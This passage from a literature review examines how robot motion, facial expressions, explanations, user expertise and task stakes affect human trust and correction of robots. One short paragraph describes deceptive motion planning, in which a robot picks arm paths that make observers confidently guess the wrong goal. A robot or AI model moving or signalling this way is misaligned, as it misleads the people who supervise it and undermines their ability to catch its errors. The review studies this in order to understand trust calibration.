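| Supporting details from software (Kim) | Relied on more | Justification rated higher |
| Sources from software (Kim) | Relied on less | Justification rated higher |

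When people became better at rejecting errors, their trust ratings sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same, so these ratings are a poor guide to which explanations help. The explanations that helped mostly gave people information that could conflict with the robot's decision, such as a hostile voice picked up by the microphone when the robot had called a building safe. Supporting details are less useful because a fluent system can just as easily supply them for a wrong answer.

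None of these experiments compared a faithful explanation with an unfaithful one for the same robot action. The memory exercise would suit such a test. The robot would sometimes end the exercise because the user was upset, and sometimes because it had mistaken a calm user for a frustrated one. Half of the caregivers would read the true reason and half an equally fluent false one, and all could restart the exercise. If the true reason helped, caregivers who read it would restart the exercise more often for calm users than those who read the false one, but no more often for upset users.

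## Motion and expression as signals of intent

A robot that never explains itself still gives people clues about its intentions when it moves. Someone who sees a robot arm carrying a chipped mug towards the rubbish bin can stop it before it drops the mug. Some researchers therefore design robots' movements to make their intentions easier to read. Others add glances, faces and sounds. These signals can reach people while there is still time to act, but they mostly show what the robot is trying to do, not whether it should do it or is able to.

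### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. Their experiments supported their prediction that the two properties can conflict.

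The conflict arises when possible goals are close together. If two mugs stand side by side, an efficient reach for the right-hand mug starts out almost the same as a reach for the left-hand one. Someone who knew the goal would expect this movement, but anyone else would have to wait to see which mug the robot was reaching for. If the arm swings out to the right first, an observer can identify the goal sooner, but the path is longer and more surprising.

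The legibility score uses a model of an observer who expects the robot to be efficient. Once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability that the observer assigns to a goal G is proportional to

exp(−C − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

Here C is the cost of the path so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved. C is the same for every goal, so it drops out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. What remains is how much closer the robot has come to each goal. The score is then a weighted average over the path:

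legibility = Σ f(t) × P(robot's goal | path up to t) ÷ Σ f(t)

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, when people have the most to gain from knowing the goal.

Suppose two mugs stand 20 centimetres apart on a shelf 40 centimetres in front of the gripper, and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. For simplicity, let cost be distance in units of 10 centimetres, and assume the observer initially considers both mugs equally likely. When a direct reach has covered a quarter of the distance, the gripper is 30.9 centimetres from the right-hand mug and 32.5 from the other. The difference is 0.16 units, so the probability of the right-hand mug is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.16), or about 54 percent. The exaggerated reach in the table is 10 centimetres to the right of centre at the first moment and 15 at the next two.

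| Distance covered towards the shelf | Weight | Direct reach | Exaggerated reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| Half | 2 | 60.8% | 75.8% |
| Three quarters | 1 | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| **Legibility score** | | **59.4%** | **71.4%** |

An observer who acts once they are 75 percent sure could act halfway through the exaggerated reach, but would have to wait until the last quarter of the direct one. The exaggerated path is about 5 centimetres longer.

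The score doesn't penalise a robot for going far out of its way, because the cost of the path so far drops out. A planner that maximised the score alone could therefore produce absurdly wide swings, so Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limit how surprising the path can be. In their studies with novice users, legibility rose within this limit. Beyond it, people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew the goal. *Through the Clutter* (2024) reports that, in a comparison of ten legibility frameworks, a rival method by Bodden and colleagues performed best.

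### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested legible motion with a physical robot. Eighteen people filled tea orders with it. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person fetched the ingredients for that colour. People could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

Each participant worked with three "programs", in varying order: one used legible motion, one predictable motion and one functional motion, which reaches the goal without hitting anything but may twist and turn. The researchers deliberately made the functional program a poor one by generating several paths for each reach and picking the least legible. All the movements took the same amount of time, and the main test was an order for which the cups stood close together.

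People identified the cup the robot was reaching for 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion gave no advantage because the direct reach was already clear enough. Similarly, in the maze experiments, a highlighted path helped only when the maze was hard.

The time saved did not clearly shorten the whole task. Fifteen people finished the order sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not significant. Videos showed that some people guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to make sure. That second look could be worth the time in a task where a wrong guess mattered more.

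Twelve people preferred the legible program, but their trust ratings for legible motion and predictable motion (an ordinary efficient reach) did not differ significantly. Both received significantly higher trust ratings than functional motion. Later accounts can leave out which motions were compared. The abstract of Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), says that predictability and legibility increase ratings such as trust, which is true only in comparison with functional motion. A 2025 study of robot corrections cites the tea experiment as evidence that legible motion can improve trust, but the experiment found no significant improvement over predictable motion.

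People also misremembered or reinterpreted what they had seen. They tended to rate legible motion as more predictable, and some said the direct reach was inefficient or first headed for the wrong cup. Yet when 16 other people imagined the movement they expected and then watched both versions on video, they chose the direct reach about 70 percent of the time. Dragan and colleagues think that people who find a movement easy to work with come to believe it is what they would have expected. Asking people whether a robot moved predictably may therefore measure how well the work went.

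The functional program also always reached the right cup, but people trusted it less. They had some reason to, because it was harder to work with and one of the statements they rated was about doing "the right thing at the right time". But some also read intentions into paths that a planner had generated partly at random. One said the robot had "tricked me", and a couple rated this program the most intelligent of the three.

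### When the robot reaches for the wrong thing

The legibility score is based on the goal the robot is pursuing, even if that goal is wrong. If the person in the mug example wanted the left-hand mug, the exaggerated reach for the right-hand one would still score 71.4 percent. Legible motion should therefore help people notice sooner when the robot is pursuing the wrong goal. It could also make people trust a robot that performs poorly, because an arm that moves with obvious purpose may look competent.

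The tea experiment could not show either effect, since the person's job was to match whatever cup the robot chose. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested correction directly. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they chose. The robot headed for the right hole in 75 percent of trials for half of the participants and in 25 percent for the rest. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading, with ten people in each of the six combinations of accuracy and motion.

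The researchers expected legible motion to lead to earlier and more accurate corrections, but found no evidence of either. The first two rows of the table show how much of the path remained when people stepped in, and the last two rows combine all three kinds of motion.

| | Robot right in 25% of trials | Robot right in 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Path remaining at correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
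| Path remaining at correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The experiment may have given legible motion little chance to help. In half of the failures, the robot aimed for a spot outside the holes, near the correct one. A swing that separates red from blue does little to show whether the shape will land in the red hole or just beside it. People also had no strong reason to hurry, since they believed their pay depended on how many shapes ended up in the right place, and a last-moment correction counted as much as an early one. Wang and colleagues add that groups of ten may have been too small to detect an effect. Good evidence shows that legible motion lets people infer a goal sooner, at least when the goals are hard to tell apart. People may plausibly also correct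 a wrong goal sooner as a result, but the one direct test here did not find that they do.

The robot's record mattered much more than its style of movement. With legible and predictable motion, people stepped in earlier with the robot that had the better record. Overall, they also missed fewer of its failures and interrupted more of its successes. The researchers had predicted that people would correct the better robot later and miss more of its mistakes. The observer model also suggests that people should be slow to notice the mistakes of a robot they trust. For example, someone who is 95 percent sure that the robot will take the left-hand mug would still give the right-hand mug only a 20 percent chance after seeing three quarters of an exaggerated reach for it.

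In signal detection terms, sensitivity calculated from the averages was about the same for both robots (3.3 for the worse one and 3.2 for the better one). The bias moved from −0.4 to 0.3, so people leaned towards leaving the worse robot alone and correcting the better one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness as another possible explanation, although the worse robot needed 48 corrections by hand.

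There is still no direct evidence on whether legible motion raises trust in a poor robot. Participants in the correction experiment filled in a trust questionnaire, but the paper does not report the answers. The low ratings for functional motion in the tea experiment show that the way a robot moves can affect trust even when it always reaches the right cup. A robot that moves gracefully towards the wrong cup may therefore get more trust than it deserves, but no participant in that experiment worked with such a robot.

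A robot's movement can also mislead people. Dragan extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. A planner could, for instance, search for the path that makes the observer most confident in a wrong guess about which mug the robot will pick up. People who have learned to read a robot's intentions from its arm movements would be the easiest to mislead this way.

### Showing what a robot cannot do

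Designers of legible motion assume that the robot can reach its goal. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes movements for a robot that can't, such as one whose gripper has closed on a cup too heavy to lift. If the robot simply stopped, an onlooker might not know what it had been trying to do, or might think its software had crashed.

Their method keeps the gripper where it is and moves the rest of the arm and body in the direction the gripper would have gone. With the heavy cup, the elbow rises. With a shelf that won't move, the elbow, shoulder and base press forward. In preliminary studies, people found the robot's aim clearer when it made this movement quickly, returned at a moderate speed and repeated the cycle three times.

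In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new movement, and half saw the robot back away and return to the point of failure three times. Of those who saw the new movement, 95 percent identified the robot's goal, compared with 60 percent of the other group. They also ranked the true cause of the failure higher among five possible causes (an average rank of 2.0, compared with 3.0, where 1 is the top). The new movement helped people recognise the goal most when the robot was trying to push the shelf, since a hand on a cup already suggests lifting.

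After seeing both versions, participants rated the robot with the new movement as more trustworthy and a better teammate, and were more willing to work with it again, even though both versions had failed at the same tasks. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that expressive motion raises trust in a robot that cannot do the job. But the extra trust was not necessarily a mistake, because a robot that makes its problem clear is easier to help, and participants also said they wanted to help it more.

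The movement shows something about the robot's ability, which ordinary legible motion does not. Someone who sees that the cup is too heavy for the robot can take it and avoid giving the robot a heavier one. Kwon and colleagues hope that people will also form more accurate expectations about other tasks, but they did not measure this. They could have asked participants which of several other objects the robot could lift. If people who saw the new movement had chosen correctly more often, their higher trust would look much more like calibration.

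The method can express only failures in which the gripper cannot move something where it needs to go, not failures to grasp or see an object. The robot also has to detect that it is stuck. If it wrongly registers a cup as lifted, it will continue as if the lift had succeeded.

### Hesitation and gaze

A robot can also signal through the timing of a movement. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) describes an earlier study in which the timing of an arm's movement helped people attribute meaning to the movement. People may attribute the wrong meaning, though. An arm carrying a full glass may slow down because its estimate of where to put the glass is uncertain, because slowing helps prevent a spill, or because it slows down at the end of every movement. A pause is evidence of a coming mistake only if pauses come more often before mistakes than before successes.

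Gaze can show a robot's goal before its arm moves. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which gaze helped people and robots coordinate and also influenced how people judged the robot socially. One effect can occur without the other. If a robot's eyes are only drawn on a screen and its camera is in its chest, the eyes may turn towards a glass that the camera has missed. A person who sees the eyes move would be more confident that the robot has detected the glass, and less likely to warn it. Mazzola and colleagues likewise think that bodily expressions can help people infer a robot's internal states when they match its intentions, but that careless design leads to misinterpretation.

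### Glad and sad faces

Naderi and colleagues measured how trust changed when a robot reacted to its own successes and failures. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. After a success, it showed a glad face and gave a brief spoken confirmation. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust after each event, and the table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

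| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success with the glad display | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Before the first task, average trust was 65.3. The apology recovered 44 percent of the trust lost in the fetching task and 38 percent of that lost in the counting task, though the robot had done nothing to show it would do better next time.

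This looks like inflation, and the separate parts of the questionnaire partly support that reading. In the fetching task, warmth ratings returned to the high 70s after the apology, while competence ratings rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Most people evidently distinguished a pleasant robot from a capable one. But no new performance justified even the smaller rise in competence ratings, unless people took the apology as a sign that the robot could at least recognise its mistakes.

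The experiment had no comparison group that saw a failure without an apology, so trust might have recovered somewhat anyway once the first annoyance had passed. The glad face always followed a success, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the success. The study therefore supports the claim that trust can rise after an apology with no new evidence of ability, but not the claim that the face and voice caused the whole rise.

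Reactions also varied between participants. Among the five with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology. Several sceptical participants said that on a noisy building site, under time pressure, they would prefer immediate action to an apology. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but the complaint is reasonable, because someone waiting for a brick can already see that it hasn't arrived and a sad face adds no information they need.

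A person may not notice a wrong count, however, until they run out of bricks. A diagnostic expression of doubt would be useful if it appeared with the number, before anyone acted on it. The sad face in the experiment came after the failure, as an appeal for another chance. It may persuade people to keep using the robot, but it doesn't help them decide which count to check.

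## User expertise and task stakes

An experienced bricklayer might notice that a robot has miscounted the bricks, while a new apprentice might not. Either of them would probably look more carefully if a wrong count could stop work for a day. A transparency display that improves one person's judgement may therefore not help someone else, or the same person on a different task.

To show that user expertise or task stakes change a display's effect, researchers have to find an interaction, which is a difference in that effect between groups or situations. Suppose a display raises correct decisions from 60 to 80 percent among beginners and from 85 to 87 percent among experts. The gains are 20 and 2 percentage points, so the interaction is 18 points. Both gains need to come from the same experiment. If one study tests beginners with a search robot and another tests experts with a delivery robot,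 the difference may come from the robots.

### Three kinds of expertise

People can know the task, robots in general, or one particular robot. A firefighter understands burning buildings but may know nothing about robots. An engineer may know how a search robot plans its route but not how fire spreads. A volunteer who has spent a month with the robot may know only that it gets lost in smoke.

If transparency calibrates trust, people who know the task should make good use of a robot's reasons, because they can compare them with what they already know. If it inflates trust, beginners should be the easiest to persuade, and any kind of knowledge should offer some protection. On the conditional view, knowing the task should help people only when it lets them check what the robot shows, and the display should add little for experts who could have judged the robot's action without it.

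### A teammate that explains itself in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, compared people who differed in their skill at the task. Thirty people built a four-level house in the video game Minecraft with a simulated robot that gathered materials and made parts but could not build. Each person built the house first alone and then three times with the robot. In one of these three builds the robot gave no explanation, in another it showed a short phrase about its current decision, and in another it showed a decision tree, a small flow chart of how it chose its actions. Participants thought they were working with three different robots, but all three ran the same program.

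Times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers classed 17 people as experts and 13 as novices. Novices finished significantly sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts took significantly longer when the robot explained itself. They were also slower when the robot showed both how it chose its own actions and its guess about what they were doing.

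Paleja and colleagues think that reading the explanations took the experts more time than it saved. That is plausible, because the team had tuned the robot to be helpful, and a skilled player could probably guess what it would do. In a separate experiment in the same paper, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about the robot. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand its decisions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next. The tree gave people the best understanding of the robot, but it did not speed up the novices.

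The experiment supports the conditional view's prediction that experts will gain less from a display. It is weak evidence about calibration, though, because how long people took to build a house doesn't show whether they relied on the robot when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. The ratings give some support to the inflation view. Overall, participants rated the robot as more intelligent with the tree than without an explanation, although its program was the same and explanations had slowed the experts down. Trust was also significantly higher with the tree, but only among the 15 people who did not see the robot's guesses about them.

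The paper's main text reports separate tests for novices and experts, not a direct test of the interaction. The two results were significant and in opposite directions, so the explanations probably did affect the groups differently. But the novices' gain came from the short phrase, while the experts' loss came from explanations in general. The "novices" were also only slower players, since everyone had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Someone who had never played might have needed the tree, or might not have had time to look at it.

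### Faith in numbers among people who know AI

In *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), people with and without a background in AI watched videos of three robots fetching food for trapped explorers. All three robots made the same moves across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava, and all reached the food. One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language, one described its moves without giving reasons, and one showed its Q-values, which are numerical estimates of how good each action was. Huang's team also used Q-values to find critical situations.

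People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers more than was warranted, and those with the background were more prone to do so. According to *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), a follow-up, people without that background took their failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot must be intelligent.

Displaying Q-values inflates people's trust, as the inflation view holds, but contrary to that view, knowledge of AI doesn't protect them from this effect. If a robot displays a Q-value of 8.2 for a step to the left, an AI researcher watching the video knows what the number means but can't tell whether it is accurate, because that depends on what the robot learned in training.

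The numbers were also the faithful explanation, since the robot chose whichever action had the highest value. The plain-language reasons came from a method for generating what a person might have been thinking if they had made the same move. An explanation can therefore be accurate about what produced an action and still give a false impression of the robot to people who cannot judge the information in it.

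Both groups saw all three robots, so they can be compared within a single study. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people a background in AI, so the groups may also have differed in age or comfort with mathematics. The experiment measured impressions, such as confidence in the robot and its perceived intelligence. Participants had no decision to make, so it can't show whether the AI group would also have relied more on a bad robot. Numbers don't always impress people, though, since probability scores did not raise trust in Silva's quiz.

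### Knowing where a particular robot fails

Talone (2019), in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, studied knowledge of one robot. Participants guarded the edge of a search area in virtual reality while a robot looked for target objects inside it. The robot was 90 percent reliable in some surroundings and 10 percent reliable in others. Some participants received complete information about the robot's reliability and what affected it, while others received very little.

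People with complete information relied on the robot more when it performed well and less when it performed poorly. This is good evidence for calibration, because a general change in willingness to rely on the robot could not have produced both effects. The information helped people predict when the robot would do worse, as would a warning that a search robot is worse at finding people in mountains. However, few people would send out a robot that was wrong nine times in ten. If a robot's reliability fell from 90 to 75 percent in the dark, people would have less reason to change their behavior, and knowing about the drop might help them less.

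Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, describes an experiment in which knowledge of the machine improved students' trust more than it improved their decisions. The 161 students supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled the vehicles in the drones' photographs as enemies or friends, and the students could accept a label or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one was right only 70 percent of the time. Half of the students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response.

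Without this information, students who had an unreliable drone trusted all four drones about equally. With it, their trust matched each drone's accuracy better, but they identified targets only slightly more accurately. The difference from Talone's result makes sense because Talone's participants could tell from the surroundings when the robot was likely to fail. Shaw's students knew which drone was worse, but not which three of its ten labels were wrong, so they still had to look at the photographs.

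Talone and Shaw both varied what people knew about the machine. Neither experiment can show whether a live display of a robot's confidence would help people who already know the robot's weaknesses more or less than it would help newcomers. Comparing Talone's participants with people in the confidence experiments who had not been told about the robot's weaknesses would not answer this, because the robots and tasks were too different.

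People can also learn a robot's weaknesses by watching it fail. *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, a dissertation, found that people trusted an automated system less after experiencing its failures in training. Other kinds of training raise trust. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Trust & Teaming* reports that construction workers' trust in a demolition robot increased three times more after virtual reality training than after traditional training. Testing real workers is unusual, but higher trust is not in itself a good result, because a worker standing next to a demolition robot needs to know when to step back.

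### Personal attitudes and a security robot

People bring attitudes as well as knowledge to their interactions with a robot. In Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), *Trust in the Danger Zone*, 118 psychology students played the role of soldiers checking a convoy's route through a simulated town. At each of 24 scenes, a robot declared the area safe or threatening and gave its reason in a text message. Half of the students received reasons based on physical evidence, such as chemicals or a metal object, and the rest received reasons based on psychology, such as signs of stress in people's faces.

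The kind of reason had no significant overall effect on trust and accounted for only 0.3 percent of the variation. Attitudes the students reported beforehand accounted for about a quarter, although the researchers acknowledge that some of this was probably chance because they tested so many attitudes. The table gives the correlations between three of these attitudes and trust in the robot during the task.

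| Attitude reported beforehand | Physical reasons | Psychological reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on a robot partner | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Confident in robots' psychological judgements | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Dislikes interacting with robots | −0.21 | −0.38 |

The differences in the top two rows were significant, so the effect of the message's content depended on the reader. Students' opinions of robots mattered more when the robot claimed to read people's emotions. This seems reasonable, because most people have some idea of what a chemical sensor does, but few know whether a machine can recognise hostility in a face, so people may rely on their general opinion of robots to judge that claim.

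The experiment shows only that the two kinds of reason had about the same average effect on trust. Every student received some kind of reason, so it doesn't show that transparency itself has little effect. Lin and colleagues had the students rate their trust and their willingness to act on the robot's recommendations, but never told them whether the robot had been right.

The strongest influence on trust was whether the robot's assessment matched what the students could see. Trust was about 4 out of 5 when the robot called a calm street safe, or called a run-down street full of angry people threatening, and about 2.5 when its assessment didn't match the scene. Lin and colleagues consider this rational, and it generally is, but a robot with chemical sensors is most valuable when it finds a bomb in a street that looks safe, and that is one of the cases in which students trusted it least. When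 the robot called a calm-looking scene threatening, students trusted it more if it gave a physical reason. The right kind of reason may therefore matter most when the robot detects something that people can't see. Only one of the 24 scenes was of this kind, so this needs another test.

### What makes a mistake costly

Stakes also depend on how much harm a mistake can do, how long people have to look for one, whether they can correct it afterwards, and who bears the loss, since the person the robot might hurt is often not the one watching it.

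The calibration view suggests that people will read a display more carefully when a mistake would be serious, provided they have time. The inflation view doesn't give a single prediction, because results from Nayyar's team and from Langer conflict on whether high stakes make empty reasons more persuasive.

On the conditional view, people should check more when a failure would be dangerous or irreversible, and less when they are short of time or somebody else bears the loss. In the example of the robot that carries trays of glasses, looking at the path on the floor for half a minute saved an average of 1.8 minutes of sweeping. Suppose a cleaner does the sweeping, and the person watching the robot cares only a quarter as much about the cleaner's time as about their own. The check is then worth only 0.45 minutes to them, so they skip it, even though it would still save more time than it takes.

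### Odd requests from a faulty robot

People in the experiment by Salem and colleagues trusted a faulty home robot less but followed its unusual requests about as often. What they were willing to do depended partly on whether they could undo the effects. Someone who burns a letter at a robot's request can't recover it if the robot turns out to be wrong, but someone who only moves it to the cellar can fetch it back, so they lose little by complying without asking why.

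This result fits the calibration view a little poorly. Seeing a robot make mistakes is about as direct as evidence of its quality can be, and people who saw the mistakes did trust it less, but their lower trust had little effect on whether they followed its requests. Following a robot's request isn't always a sign of reliance, though. Participants may have assumed that the researchers had approved anything the robot might ask for, and people in an experiment seldom own the things that an odd request would damage.

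The robot made different requests, and the experiment varied its faults but not what it explained. The experiment therefore gives no evidence on whether a reason would persuade people to carry out a harmless request but not an irreversible one. Researchers could test this by having the same faulty robot make both kinds of request, with and without a reason.

### Money at risk

Shaw also reports an experiment that varied the stakes directly. Thirty people each received $50 and then defended a no-fly zone in a seven-minute simulation, alongside an autonomous teammate that guarded its own area. Participants who scored too few points lost $10 in one group and $40 in the other. Those with $40 at risk took over in the teammate's area more often.

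The scoring rules show when taking over made sense. For the more valuable kind of enemy, the participant gained 50 points if the teammate destroyed it in its own area, gained 30 by destroying it there themselves, and lost 30 if it got through. Let *p* be the chance that the teammate would succeed. If the participant was certain to succeed, leaving the enemy to the teammate was better when

50*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 30, which means *p* > 0.75

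The rule for the less valuable enemies gives the same answer. The amount of money at risk doesn't appear in the calculation, so a person trying only to maximize points should have taken over equally often in both groups. The people with more to lose probably intervened because they were more anxious to avoid failure, not because they had learned anything about their teammate.

Fewer enemies got through when participants had more money at risk, but those participants did not score significantly higher. Both can be true because taking over can stop an enemy that the teammate would have missed, but it gives up 20 points whenever the teammate would have succeeded. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high and so make unnecessary work for themselves.

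*The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* found mixed evidence on whether people trust an autonomous teammate less at higher risk. It comes from the same university as Shaw's report and may describe the same first experiment, so the two may not be independent. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation* found that stress and a financial incentive both affected how people relied on a reliable AI software partner, and the incentive had the stronger effect. In the maze experiments, a bigger bonus for correct answers reduced overreliance when the mazes were hardest.

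Yagoda (2013) warns in *You Want Me to Use THAT Robot?* that someone who trusts a robot highly may use it even for a high-risk task that it isn't properly set up for. This overtrust happens before the task begins, so a display of the robot's confidence in each decision would come too late to prevent it. The operator would need to see beforehand what the robot is equipped to do.

### Varying stakes and information together

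Stakes can affect reliance without changing the effect of transparency. Talone varied both the consequences of the search robot's mistakes and the information people had about its reliability, which comes closer to testing whether stakes change that effect. The consequences did not affect how appropriately people relied on the robot. This result doesn't directly test the interaction, because information could still have helped more at high risk than at low risk even if reliance was equally appropriate on average at both levels. The high risk was also simulated, so it may not have worried people much.

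In Lin and colleagues' experiment, students saw scenes with few, some or many signs of danger. The two kinds of reason did not differ in their effect on trust as the danger increased, except in combination with the robot's verdict. That interaction was significant but small, and it came mostly from the single calm-looking scene that the robot called threatening. The experiment does test transparency and danger together, but it compares two kinds of explanation and measures only ratings.

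Langer's copying machine experiment also varied both the reason and the stakes, and its results fit the conditional view. But it didn't involve a robot, and the later replication did not reproduce the effect of empty reasons. Time pressure is even harder to assess, because everyone in Nayyar's simulated evacuation saw a countdown. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the robot's message would have worked differently without one.

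### How far laboratory stakes resemble real ones

People who die in a simulated search can start again, and participants who lose $40 of the $50 they were given still leave with $10. Shaw chose $40 because earlier research had found that people become averse to losses at about that amount. Putting $40 at risk is a sensible way to make a loss matter in a laboratory, but it provides little evidence about mistakes that could injure someone.

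Lin and colleagues measured students' anxiety to check whether their simulated danger felt real. Average anxiety rose from 1.6 out of 5 in the calmest scenes to 2.6 in the most threatening, so the scenes had some effect, though most students were probably far from frightened. Students who felt more anxious did not trust the robot more or less than the others. Stronger fear might affect trust, but a study of this kind can't ethically produce it.

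Low stakes could bias experiments in either direction. They may make people careless, so laboratories would exaggerate how often people accept bad advice without checking. But real emergencies also bring fear and leave less time to think, which could make people check less than they do in a laboratory. More people followed the robot in Robinette's staged fire than in the simulated evacuations, but the robots and surroundings also differed, so we can't tell whether realism caused the difference.

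Trained professionals would be a better guide to serious work, because they know the task and formed their habits where mistakes have consequences. The participants who built houses in Paleja's study were 18 to 23 years old, and those acting as soldiers in Lin's were psychology students. The instructor pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment had far more relevant experience and benefited from updates on the system's confidence, but they were flying a simulator. Because all of them were experts, the experiment can't show whether beginners would have gained more or less. It would also be risky to assume that surgeons or drivers would respond like pilots.

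A field experiment could switch a robot's display on for some shifts and off for others, record when workers overrode the robot, and check afterwards whether they were right. This would be practical for small mistakes that a warehouse robot makes often, but much harder for dangerous ones. If a robot makes one dangerous move in 10,000 trips and the site runs 1,000 trips a day, researchers would see about nine such moves in three months. Even if the display halved the number that workers failed to stop, nine cases would be too few to show it.

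## Robot failures and repeated use

Someone who works beside a warehouse robot for months will see it succeed many times and occasionally fail. That experience could correct the trust they formed from an early explanation that made the robot sound better than it is. If so, inflated trust would mainly be a problem for newcomers, and short laboratory experiments would exaggerate the problem. But people learn little about the faults of a robot that seldom fails. When it does fail, its explanation may also restore their trust without making the next failure any less likely.

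### Leaving a new robot unwatched

Neglect tolerance originally described how well a robot performs when nobody attends to it. *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) uses the term for people's willingness to do their own work while a robot acts alone. Sixty people played the video game Snake on a laptop while a small robot crossed a map about a metre wide beside them. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. Each person watched one run on each of three maps, and the robot entered a wrong square in two of the three runs. Participants thought they were watching three robots, but it was one robot with a different colour of tape on its back each time.

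All participants heard which squares to report, and half also heard that the robot "is programmed to avoid" those squares. To estimate how closely people watched the robot, the researchers counted key presses and lost games around the moments when an error could occur, reasoning that people play worse while watching a robot. They did not record where people looked.

On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games than those who had not. By the third map, the difference had disappeared. The change across the maps was significant (p = 0.045 for key presses and 0.014 for lost games), but the comparisons between individual groups were not, and the explanation had no significant effect over the whole experiment. Rosenthal and Carter think that the explanation helped while the robot was new to people, and that everyone understood its behaviour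 by the third run. But everyone saw the maps in the same order, so something about the third map could also have removed the difference.

The explanation made the robot sound more reliable than it was, but people who heard it were not significantly slower to report its errors than people who didn't. Both groups reported errors quickly and accurately. The explanation therefore seems to have reduced needless watching without making people careless, at least in runs that lasted about a minute.

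The questionnaires did not show this change. People rated the robot as less trustworthy and less reliable after a run with an error, but the explanation had no significant effect on those ratings. Only people who had heard the explanation gave significantly higher ratings of malfunction after an error than after a clean run, presumably because only they knew what the robot was supposed to avoid.

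### What a run of successes teaches

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, followed trust over a much longer imagined period. They asked 110 people to picture themselves on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between an entertaining jungle trip and a boring drive to a village, where they could check the feeding and call for help if it had failed. The cat could survive for two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

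| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In all, 58 percent of the cats died. Participants who owned a pet did not do significantly better than those who did not.

The robot never explained itself, but before the trip participants watched a video in which it prepared food either well or badly, and they read either good or bad customer reviews. The video made a large difference to initial trust (6.5 against 3.5). After a week of successful feeding, the gap had shrunk to less than a point, and the smaller effect of the reviews had disappeared. Neither the video nor the reviews significantly affected how often people checked or how many cats died.

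This supports the idea that experience soon outweighs a first impression, but here it outweighed useful impressions too. People who had seen the robot botch a meal had good reason to keep checking, but a week of successes largely removed their doubts. Experience can correct inflated trust only if the robot fails while people are still watching. A feeder that fails on one day in twenty has about a one-in-three chance of getting through 21 days without a failure, so three good weeks are weak evidence that it is safe to leave a cat with it for a fourth.

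After the failures, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less than people who had read bad ones (3.0 against 3.9), so the good reviews may have made the disappointment worse. An explanation that oversells a robot might have the same effect, though the experiment did not test one.

Ullrich and colleagues treat not checking as a sign of overtrust, which is debatable. By the third week, people were checking 2.3 times a week. Spread evenly, that is one check every third day, so one would always have fallen within the three bad days. If a single check was enough to save the cat, people were checking about often enough on average, but some checked too rarely or at the wrong times. Some may also have cared more about watching jungle videos than about keeping an imaginary cat safe.

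### Trust after the robot's mistakes

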